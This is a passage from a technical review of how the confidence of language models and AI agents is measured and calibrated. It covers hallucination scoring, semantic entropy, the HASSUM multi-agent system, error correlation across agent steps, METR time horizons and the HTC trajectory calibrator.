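The remedy proposed by Kalai and colleagues is to change how the main tests are scored, instead of adding more specialised tests for hallucination. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, guessing pays only when

$$p-k(1-p)>0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three, it should be more than 75% sure.

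Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models, has a net score that works like the one-point penalty. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}.$$

This is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 questions, each asked once.

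At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Other leading models guessed far more often. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On September 9, it reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Both September figures come from an earlier version of the test, before the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so they are not strictly comparable with the November figures.

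A model can know a lot and still have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest share the firm had measured at the time. But it attempted 93.4% of them, and about a quarter of those attempts were wrong. A user who assumes the model knows the answer whenever it gives one would be misled fairly often.

These figures fit the argument about incentives reasonably well. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate fell by 41 points while its accuracy rose only modestly, so a developer can evidently change how often a model guesses without changing its accuracy much. The figures do not establish how much of the guessing comes from the way tests are scored. Still, scoring has begun to change, and the firm's main index now gives a low hallucination rate half as much weight as accuracy.

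### When a model repeats the same mistake

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three different answers have an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers, so the method would have flagged them as guesses.

When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3, never the correct 1. Two groups of answers have an entropy of at most 1 bit, compared with a maximum of 3.32 bits for ten different answers, so the model's confidence appears fairly high. If it had answered 2 every time, the entropy would have been zero, the same as for a model that always gives the right answer.

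The main weakness of every measure based on agreement is that it cannot detect when a model has settled on a wrong answer, only when the model is unsure between answers. A model may have picked up a common misconception from its training text or make the same reasoning error each time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such cases. Taking more samples does not help, because it only gives a more precise measure of the model's preference for the wrong answer.

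The problem is serious where mistakes can cause serious harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use. Such a gate could stop a dose that changes from one answer to the next, but it would let through an outdated dose that the model gives every time.

The problem of models repeating the same wrong answer may also matter more as models improve. In a 2026 experiment with the agent system HASSUM, the small models that answered the questions had an average semantic entropy of 0.949. When GPT-5.4 replaced them, the average fell to 0.058 and the median was practically zero. The system's accuracy stayed the same, and more than a fifth of its final answers were still wrong, but there was almost no disagreement left to help find those errors.

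### HASSUM: checking an answer before the next agent uses it

*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) introduces HASSUM. One agent, called the CEO, divides a question into parts, gives them to worker agents and combines their answers. HASSUM checks how stable a worker's answer is before the CEO uses it, to keep errors from carrying forward.

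The system generates four more answers from the worker and calculates semantic entropy along with another measure, semantic density. For density, a small model turns each answer $y_i$ into a list of numbers $\phi(y_i)$, an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The density of $N$ answers is their average closeness:

$$D=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}K\bigl(\phi(y_i),\phi(y_j)\bigr).$$

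The function $K$ is largest when two embeddings coincide and falls as they move apart. Density tends to drop when answers are vague or cover different topics. It can stay high when answers on the same topic contradict each other, because the embeddings of "G12C" and "G12D" may be very close together even though only one answer is right. Entropy should reflect that difference.

The CEO accepts an answer if its density is at least 0.8 and its entropy is at most 1.1. Otherwise it usually rephrases the question, tries another worker or consults several, and then checks again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Knowlton and colleagues appear to use natural logarithms, since the median entropy they report for the small workers, 1.055, matches that of five answers split into groups of 2, 2 and 1. On that scale the entropy cutoff is lenient, because five answers fail it only if they fall into at least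 four groups. The answers about the Eiffel Tower would have an entropy of 0.95 and pass it.

In most experiments, the workers were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the CEO was a version of Google's Gemini Flash. The table compares the system's accuracy with and without the two measures.

| Test | Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions that need several facts | 70% | 78% |
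| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | 19% | 41% |
| JailbreakBench | Handling disguised harmful requests safely | 25% | 61% |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR | Long deductions | 73% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro Law | Multiple-choice questions on law | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue | Questions that link several facts | 55% | 45% |
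| HotpotQA | Questions that link several facts | 68% | 54% |

The differences on IFBench, MMLU-Pro Law and GSM8K are within the margin of error, since each result is based on only 100 questions. The losses on MuSiQue and HotpotQA are harder to attribute to chance. On both benchmarks, extra rounds of questioning corrected few mistakes and turned many correct answers into wrong ones, mostly because the workers returned to the same faulty reasoning.

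One StrategyQA question asked whether the founder of the University of Pittsburgh had much in common with the television judge Judith Sheindlin. A worker named the wrong founder. The densities of the two partial answers were 0.75 and 0.72, so the CEO asked again, consulted a specialist agent and eventually reached the right answer. In a separate run with density as the only check, the first answer scored 0.65 and the CEO rephrased the question. The new answer relied on the same wrong founder but scored 0.803, just above the cutoff, and the CEO accepted it.

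Using either measure alone lowered the StrategyQA score. Cognizant's *Building More Reliable Multi-Agent Systems with Semantic Uncertainty* (2026) reports 70% with neither measure, 66% with density alone, 64% with entropy alone and 78% with both. Knowlton and colleagues say this is because each measure catches what the other misses. That may be right, but they ran most configurations only once. Using both measures also gives the system two ways to trigger another attempt, so some of the improvement may come from trying more often. A control that retried just as often, but at random, would help to settle this.

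### Cost, and the problem of comparing actions

Generating ten extra answers to a short question takes little computation. But an agent that generates five answers at each of 20 steps produces 100 outputs instead of 20, not counting any computation needed to group them. Repeating a 15-minute coding run ten times takes two and a half hours of running time, though people do repeat whole runs when they test an agent before putting it to use. In everyday operation, it makes more sense to save repeated sampling for steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment.

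Grouping also becomes difficult with payments. Lin and colleagues point out that most methods for measuring a model's uncertainty were developed on single questions. Entailment suits answers to questions because they can be true or false, but an instruction to a payment system is neither. Suppose the refund agent, sampled five times, proposes returning €80 to the customer's card three times and issuing €80 in store credit twice. The wording is similar, but the customer gets money in one case and store credit in the other. Conversely, a search by order number and a search by the customer's email address look different but may open the same record.

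Comparing the exact commands would separate the card from the voucher, but it would also count the two searches as a disagreement. Comparing the results comes closer to what matters, but it requires a copy of the shop's systems for trying out each action, because the shop can't pay five refunds just to compare them. Even then, two actions may have the same result only some of the time. Cancelling an order and placing it again in the new size has the same result as changing the size, unless someone else buys the last jacket in between.

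Disagreement about actions can also be harmless. If the agent can read either the order or the refund policy first, and chooses each half the time, the entropy is 1 bit even though neither choice is a mistake. Agreement between samples doesn't show that the agent's data is correct. If the shop's database wrongly lists a parcel as delivered, all five samples may refuse the refund.

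## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole run

Asking an agent for its confidence, or comparing its repeated answers, can produce a score for every step of a run. The refund shop needs a score for the run as a whole, because the customer is only helped if the right amount reaches the right account. A tempting way to get one is to multiply the step scores. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of success, this gives

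$$0.95^{20}\approx0.36.$$

Researchers have used this multiplication rule to score a model's reasoning step by step. Others take the lowest step score or an average, as Oh and colleagues note. The average here would be 0.95 whether the run had two steps or two hundred, while multiplying reflects the greater risk of long runs. But multiplying assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, and an agent's steps usually build on each other.

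### Two steps and a coin

Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to show how far the product of the step scores can be from the run's actual success rate. An agent takes two steps, and both succeed only if the coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 for each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the step scores are still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

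With more steps, the range of possible success rates is even wider. Suppose again that each of 20 steps fails in 5% of runs. The share of runs that succeed can then be anywhere from 95%, if the steps all fail in the same runs, to zero, if no two steps fail in the same run.

For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the effect has an exact formula. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes, which is 0 if they are independent and positive if they tend to succeed or fail together:

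$$P(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If both steps succeed 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, the result is $0.81+0.5\times0.3\times0.3=0.855$. Multiplying alone would give 0.81.

One version of the product is always right. The chain rule of probability multiplies each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded:

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps succeed})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(Y_t=1\mid Y_1=\dots=Y_{t-1}=1).$$

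In the example, the second step succeeds 90% of the time overall but 95% of the time after a successful first step, so the probability that both steps succeed is $0.9\times0.95=0.855$. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because doing so requires records of runs with no error so far, which become scarce at later steps. If 5% of the remaining error-free runs fail at each step, only about 377 out of 1,000 runs reach the twentieth step without an error.

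### How correlated are an agent's mistakes?

Lin and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, where a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The questions were either school mathematics or trivia, and the model answered them either in one continuous conversation or in separate ones. Each of the four combinations had 150 chains. Mistakes were measurably correlated only when the model answered mathematics questions in one conversation. That correlation was weak, at 0.089 with an interval from 0.023 to 0.159, and could easily be chance because it was the only one found in four tests.

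The products of the model's stated confidence were nevertheless far too high. They averaged between 0.65 and 0.91, while only 29% to 42% of the chains succeeded. The main cause was overconfidence in individual answers. For mathematics in one conversation, multiplying the true success rates of the four questions gives 0.372, fairly close to the 42% of chains that succeeded, but multiplying the stated confidence gives 0.840. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring the correlation lowered it by 0.048. A simple model fitted on past chains removed most of the error without taking correlation into account.

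Unrelated questions are an easy case, because no answer depends on an earlier one. Correlation matters more in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, where every action changes the agent's next situation. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on 134 games, about four times each, with a limit of 50 steps per run. After every step, a hand-coded planner calculated how far the agent was from its goal. A step counted as wrong if it increased that distance.

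The true success rates of the first 20 steps multiply to 0.490, but the agent's actual chance of getting through 20 steps without a wrong one was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the actual chance was 0.274. Some of this gap could come from mixing easy and hard games. Comparing repeated runs of the same game removes that effect, and a correlation of 0.035 remained between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct. The correlation depends heavily on what counts as a wrong step. It rose to 0.395 when only steps that made progress counted as correct. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.265 under this stricter definition and indistinguishable from zero under the more lenient one.

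### When an agent can repair its mistakes

All these products, including the chain rule, give the chance that no step fails. That equals the run's chance of success only if a failed step can never be repaired and a run without failed steps always succeeds. The first condition often doesn't hold, because agents can repair failed steps. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, notices that the customer's name doesn't match and searches again, one step has failed but the refund may still be right.

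In ALFWorld, 201 of Qwen3.5-9B's 512 runs contained a wrong step. On average, the first mistake came about a third of the way through the run, and the agent's stated confidence in that step was 0.86. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to its goal as it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of the 201 runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the agent using so many steps to undo the damage that too few remained to finish the task. Harder games may cause both more mistakes and more failures, so the mistakes may not fully explain the low success rate.

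The second condition fails too. The overall success rate of 51.4% implies that about 78% of the runs without a wrong step succeeded. The rest failed although no step had taken the agent further from its goal. A step that achieves nothing doesn't count as wrong under this definition, but it still uses up one of the 50 steps.

Counting a step as successful whenever the run can still succeed afterwards would fix both problems. A repairable mistake would then count as a success, and a step that made the task impossible to finish would count as a failure. The chain rule would give the run's exact chance of success. But someone would have to know, at every step, whether the task could still be completed. Where no planner can work this out, estimating it is nearly as hard as estimating the run's chance of success.

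### Calibration at each point in the run

The alternative is to score the run directly by comparing the agent's stated chance of success at each step with the final outcome. No one then has to decide which steps were wrong or whether the agent later corrected them.

Lin and colleagues call a run score calibrated only if it is calibrated at every step. Of the runs that reach step 10 and have a score of 0.8 there, 80% should succeed, and the same should hold at step 30. They also define a simpler measure, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). A checkpoint is a point in the run at which the agent gives a score. TC-ECE pairs each checkpoint's score with the run's final outcome and calculates the ordinary ECE over all the pairs. A run with 30 checkpoints therefore counts ten times as much as a run with three. More importantly, scores that are too low early in a run can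 cancel out scores that are too high later.

This happened in the experiment with 300 HotpotQA questions and a search tool, where a fitted correction lowered the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B and took at most six steps per run. The table groups the 954 checkpoints by step. The agent was overconfident at any step where its average estimate was higher than the share of runs that succeeded.

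| Step | Runs that reached it | Share that succeeded | Average stated chance | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 66% | 49% | 58% |
| 2 | 299 | 66% | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 256 | 68% | 84% | 69% |
| 4 | 55 | 35% | 62% | 61% |
| 5 | 29 | 28% | 56% | 59% |
| 6 | 15 | 13% | 45% | 55% |

The correction worked well for the first three steps, which account for 855 of the checkpoints. It didn't help in the last three, when someone might want to stop the run. Most runs ended at step 3, and 77% of those succeeded, so a run that was still going at step 4 was probably in trouble. The agent lowered its estimate at that point, but by much less than the success rate fell.

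Lin and colleagues found the same drift in three other tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error was twice as high, at 0.248. Its estimates were too high by 0.245 early in the run and by 0.608 late in it, though the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates went from 0.117 too low in the first ten steps to 0.420 too high in the last ten, and Llama-3.1-8B's went from 0.301 too high to 0.832 too high.

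In ALFWorld, both models' confidence scores for individual steps were too low, and increasingly so towards the end of the run. That was also where their confidence in the whole run was most excessive, so a team that checked only the step scores would have concluded that the agent was too cautious.

Agents don't always become overconfident late in a run. The coding agents that estimated their chance of success during a run became less confident as it went on, and Claude Opus 4.5's estimates ended up below its true success rate. But that experiment set its checkpoints at fractions of each run, so short and long runs counted equally at every point. Lin and colleagues' figures are step by step, so the short runs, which are often the successful ones, drop out at later steps.

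### Comparing the score with a step counter

If long runs tend to fail, a monitor could predict failure by counting steps, without asking the agent how confident it is. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple model that uses only the number of the current step. They compared its predictions with the agent's stated chance of success and with the running product of the agent's step scores.

| Model and task | Score | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
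|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated chance | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Product of step scores | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated chance | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Product of step scores | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Stated chance | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
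| | Product of step scores | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number scored better than the stated probability on all three measures. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so it tended to state higher confidence at checkpoints in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Using its scores to decide which runs to stop would have worked worse than choosing at random.

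The step number works well in ALFWorld because failing runs tend to continue towards the 50-step limit, while successful ones finish early. On HotpotQA, the runs had similar lengths and the advantage mostly disappeared. Qwen's stated chance ranked the checkpoints slightly better there than the step number, but the difference could be noise. Gemini took only 2.7 steps on average, so the step number gave a monitor no useful information (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's stated chance ranked the checkpoints clearly better, although its calibration error was more than 0.2 higher than the step counter's.

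The product of step scores ranks runs surprisingly well given its weak foundations. This is probably because a product of numbers below 1 falls with every step, so it partly reflects how many steps the run took.

The comparison slightly favours the step number on calibration, because Lin and colleagues fitted it on runs with known outcomes but used the agent's estimates unadjusted. Recalibrating the estimates closed most of the calibration gap in ALFWorld but did not make them better than the step number at ranking. The evidence on long runs comes from only two fairly small models in one game. Stronger models may do better, and a team can easily check whether its own agent's scores are more useful than a step counter.

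### What a constant failure rate would mean for long tasks

If every step has the same chance $\lambda$ of failing, given that no earlier step has failed, the chain rule gives a $(1-\lambda)^T$ chance of completing $T$ steps. The same formula works with minutes of human working time in place of steps, so it can be applied to very long tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that agents can handle. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, introduced by Kwa and colleagues (2025), is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

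A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that anyone can leave such a model alone for 27 hours, since it fails half the tasks of that length. How short must a task be for the model to succeed 99% of the time? If the failure rate is constant, the horizon $H$ works like a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=2^{-t/H}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t=H\log_2\frac{1}{S}.$$

| Chance of success | Length of task in human working time, if $H$ is 27 hours |
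|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

The constant rate is an assumption. The main evidence for it is in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), which found that it fits METR's earlier data on research-engineering tasks well. Ord suggests that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

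Other data fit a constant failure rate less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR gave that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is uncertain, with an upper limit of over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

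OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the agents had a constant failure rate over time, doubling the task length would square the success rate, giving $0.46^2\approx21\%$ for the longer tasks. In March, the estimates were 23% and 13%, where a constant failure rate would give 5% for the longer tasks.

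Both sets of figures suggest that success declines more slowly with length than the formula predicts. This sounds like good news, but it makes the 99% figure worse. If an agent still manages half the tasks at 27 hours and the curve is flatter than the formula says, it must fail more of the short ones. Adding an exponent gives a rough idea of the size of the effect:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/H)^k}.$$

A constant rate corresponds to $k=1$. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 give a $k$ of about 0.48, and OpenAI's figures give 0.47 for March and 0.44 for October. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, lowering $k$ from 1 to 0.48 cuts the task length for 99% success from 23 minutes to about 14 seconds. The 14-second figure is far outside the range of the data, so it isn't a literal estimate. But the size of the drop shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long a task an agent can do reliably.

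Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and as tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the kinds the agent is good at. This can produce a flat curve even if agents don't become more reliable as a task goes on. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. For an agent that does both, the type of task may predict success better than its length.

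The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that the tasks it added would take people far longer than the original ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's time horizons and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to 27 hours, that gives a range of 12 to 62 hours. Even with a constant failure rate, the 99% figure could then be between 10 and 54 minutes.

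A team that needs 99% reliability therefore has to measure it on its own tasks. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is above 99%, the team would need at least 299 independent runs in a row without a failure, because an agent with a success rate of exactly 99% has about a 5% chance of completing that many.

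## A calibrator trained on records of whole runs

A team that has collected runs with known outcomes can use them to fit a calibrator, a small separate program that turns the record of a run into a confidence score for the whole run. Lin and colleagues' step counter was a calibrator with one input. In January 2026, Zhang, Xiong and Wu of Salesforce introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a method whose calibrator has 48 inputs, in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*.

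### How the calibrator works

HTC starts from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it generated and to the most likely alternatives. For each step, it calculates a few summary numbers, such as the average token probability and how much the probabilities vary within the step. It then combines these into 48 features of the run, grouped into four families.

| Family | Number of features | Example |
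|---|---|---|
| Change across steps | 19 | Average token probability in the last step minus that in the first |
| First and last steps | 14 | Average token probability in the last step |
| Stability within steps | 10 | Variation of token probabilities within a step, averaged over the run |
| Length and structure | 5 | Average number of tokens per step |

If the refund agent's tokens have an average probability of 0.95 in the first step and 0.70 in the last, the first feature in the table is −0.25.

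A logistic regression turns the features $x_1,\dots,x_{48}$ into a score, using the same function $\sigma$ as Platt scaling:

$$c=\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_{48}x_{48}+b).$$

The weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ come from past runs with known outcomes $Y_i$. Fitting the model means choosing the values that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_i\ln c_i+(1-Y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]+\lambda R(w).$$

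The sum penalises scores that are far from the outcome. The term $\lambda R(w)$ penalises large weights, so that the calibrator doesn't overfit to a few hundred runs. HTC-Full penalises the squares of the weights and keeps all 48 features. HTC-Reduced penalises their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. It kept an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark.

HTC would be Platt scaling if the agent's own score were its only input. Because it also uses other features, it can give different scores to two runs with the same final confidence. Unlike Platt scaling, it can therefore change the order of the runs and improve AUROC as well as calibration.

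### Better calibration on hard questions, but little better ranking

Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics, expert knowledge and general assistant tasks, using 500 questions from most of them. The agents ran in smolagents, a simple scaffold in which an agent acts by writing Python code. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human experts on 90 to 95% of a sample. The researchers scored the calibrator only on runs they had not used to fit it. They also tried six models on one benchmark, SimpleQA, and HTC improved on the simpler scores for all six.

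The table shows three of the benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions).

| Benchmark | Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Self-reported | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last-step token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | HTC-Reduced | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
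| GPQA | Self-reported | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Last-step token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| | HTC-Reduced | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Self-reported | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| | Last-step token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| | HTC-Reduced | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell from 0.656 for self-reported confidence to 0.031 for HTC. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, and HTC's AUROC varied by about 0.02 across repeated fits.

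HTC's Brier score of 0.090 helps explain the contrast. Together with such weak ranking, it implies that the agent answered only about 10% of the questions correctly, since a constant score of 0.1 would then get $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. Someone who gave every answer a 10% chance without looking at it would do about as well as HTC on both ECE and the Brier score.

The low success rate also makes temperature scaling a weak baseline, because it can't lower a score past one half. Its ECE could hardly have fallen below 0.4 here. Platt scaling would have been a fairer test, but it wasn't included.

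Suppose a team has 500 such answers, 50 of them correct, and wants to keep the 50 most promising. Choosing at random would give it 5 correct answers on average. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.614 would give it about 9, and an AUROC of 0.644 about 10. With HTC's scores, the team would know that most of the answers it kept were wrong, but it would be hardly any better at identifying which ones.

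For one exam question, the agent had to find the frequency of the last note of the German folk song "Hänschen klein" when every interval is pure, and its answer was wrong. The average token probability in the last step was 0.973, while HTC gave a score of 0.052. That low score is weak evidence that HTC detected this error, because nine in ten answers on the exam are wrong and a calibrated score should be low for nearly all of them. The gains of about 0.1 in AUROC on the other two benchmarks are better evidence that HTC's scores reflect something about individual runs.

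Errors by the judge are another reason for caution about the hardest questions. If the judge was also wrong on 5 to 10% of the answers there, 25 to 50 labels would be faulty on a benchmark with only about 50 correct answers.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) avoided this problem by testing HTC on programming tasks with automatic checks. Across three small models and three types of task, HTC's AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800 and averaged 0.70. A simpler score based on overall token probability averaged 0.55. On one model's Python tasks, the simpler score had a far better ECE than HTC (0.002 against 0.038) but a worse AUROC (0.520 against 0.645).

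Mammen and colleagues got better results from the model's internal state, the numbers it computes before it produces a token. They took these numbers at the end of each of the agent's actions, averaged them across actions, and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. The regression had an average AUROC of 0.76. This method requires access to the model's weights, so only the company that owns the model can use it unless the model is open.

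### Feature weights as a diagnosis

Because HTC is linear, anyone can see how much each feature raised or lowered a score. Zhang and colleagues used the weights to study why agents fail. On SimpleQA, the important features came from several families. On GPQA, which needs longer reasoning, they came mostly from the first and last steps, especially the last. The researchers take this to mean that a hesitant conclusion after long reasoning is a strong sign of failure. No single feature dominated across the 40 calibrators they fitted, five for each benchmark. Even the feature that ranked in the top five most often did so in only 15 of them.

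They also pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks and fitted calibrators to one family of features at a time. The calibrator using all 48 features had an AUROC of 0.843. Stability within steps alone reached 0.828, the first and last steps 0.823, change across steps 0.794, and length and structure 0.783. The length and structure features are only counts of steps and tokens, so a team could use them without token probabilities.

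Pooling probably inflates all of these figures. A calibrator can get a high AUROC on mixed data by recognising which benchmark a run comes from and giving runs on school mathematics higher scores than runs on Humanity's Last Exam. That would explain why 0.843 is higher than HTC's AUROC on any single benchmark.

The feature names can also mislead. "Attention entropy", the feature that appears most often in the top fives, has nothing to do with a model's attention mechanism. HTC scales the token probabilities in a step to add up to 1, then calculates their entropy. For 100 tokens with equal probabilities, this gives $\ln 100\approx4.61$. If half the tokens have a probability of 1 and the other half 0.5, the result is still 4.55, whereas doubling the number of tokens adds 0.69. The feature therefore depends mainly on the length of the step, and a large weight on it may reflect length more than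 the model's uncertainty. By the published definitions, four of the 48 features are also exact copies of others under different names, so the fit can split the weight between two copies arbitrarily.

A large weight is best treated as a hint about where to look in a run's record, and it may be too coarse a hint for agents that use many tools. In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) objects that methods like HTC calculate one signal per step, whether the agent is choosing a tool, filling in its arguments or interpreting a result. If the refund agent is unsure only about the amount, averaging over a long step could easily hide its uncertainty about those few digits. Mao plans to score tool choice, arguments and interpretation separately but has not yet tested this on agents.

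### Moving the calibrator to other tasks

Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC-Reduced on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to others. The table compares it with a calibrator fitted on the target benchmark.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | AUROC | ECE if fitted on target | AUROC if fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
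| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.689 | 0.055 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.645 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted on that exam, but its ECE was 0.504. The researchers attribute this to different patterns of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the agent succeeded far more often on MMLU-Pro, so the calibrator was fitted to a success rate much too high for the exam. In that case, a Platt correction fitted on a modest number of labelled runs from the new task might be enough. Moving from SimpleQA to GPQA worsened the ranking as well, which a Platt correction can't repair.

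The researchers trained the most ambitious version, the General Agent Calibrator, on seven benchmarks together and then applied it to GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that often require planning, web searches and several tools. Its ECE of 0.118 was better than the 0.142 of a calibrator fitted on GAIA, but its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686) and its Brier score was worse (0.245 against 0.233). Giving every task a score of 50% would produce a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers' hope for a "universal reliability layer" seems premature on this evidence.

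### Token probabilities and labelled runs

The method needs little computation. Extracting the features of a 2,000-token run takes less than 10 milliseconds, and fitting the calibrator takes less than a second. Getting the token probabilities can be harder. The commercial models in the HTC experiments, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, provide them, but many newer models don't.

HTC needs token probabilities, which some models don't return, so a team may have to choose between HTC and the model it would otherwise prefer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series that says reasoning models don't support token probabilities. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that these two models return them with reasoning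 switched off, but return an empty list when the output must follow a fixed format. A 2025 Anthropic guide to using its models through OpenAI's software said that requests for token probabilities were ignored.

HTC also needs labelled runs. In tests on SimpleQA using 100 to 400 runs, its errors were lower on average and varied less than those of neural networks and other more flexible methods. But the total number of runs can be misleading when one outcome is rare. If the refund agent fails 5% of the time, 400 runs contain only about 20 failures for learning up to 48 weights.

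### Scores that need less access or no training

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, August 2026) tested how well confidence methods for single answers work on whole runs without a trained calibrator. The tests covered five models and four sets of tool-calling tasks, three of them from customer service.

How well scores based on token probabilities performed depended heavily on how the researchers combined the steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the probability of each action over the run gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first action gave 0.228. Both figures are imprecise because only 23 runs had the rarer outcome, but the difference is very large. Of the 240 results for these scores, 91 were below 0.5.

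HTC can handle this better than a fixed rule because it learns from labelled runs whether a low probability in the first step is a good or bad sign. But if this varies with the model and the task, weights that work for one agent may be wrong for another.

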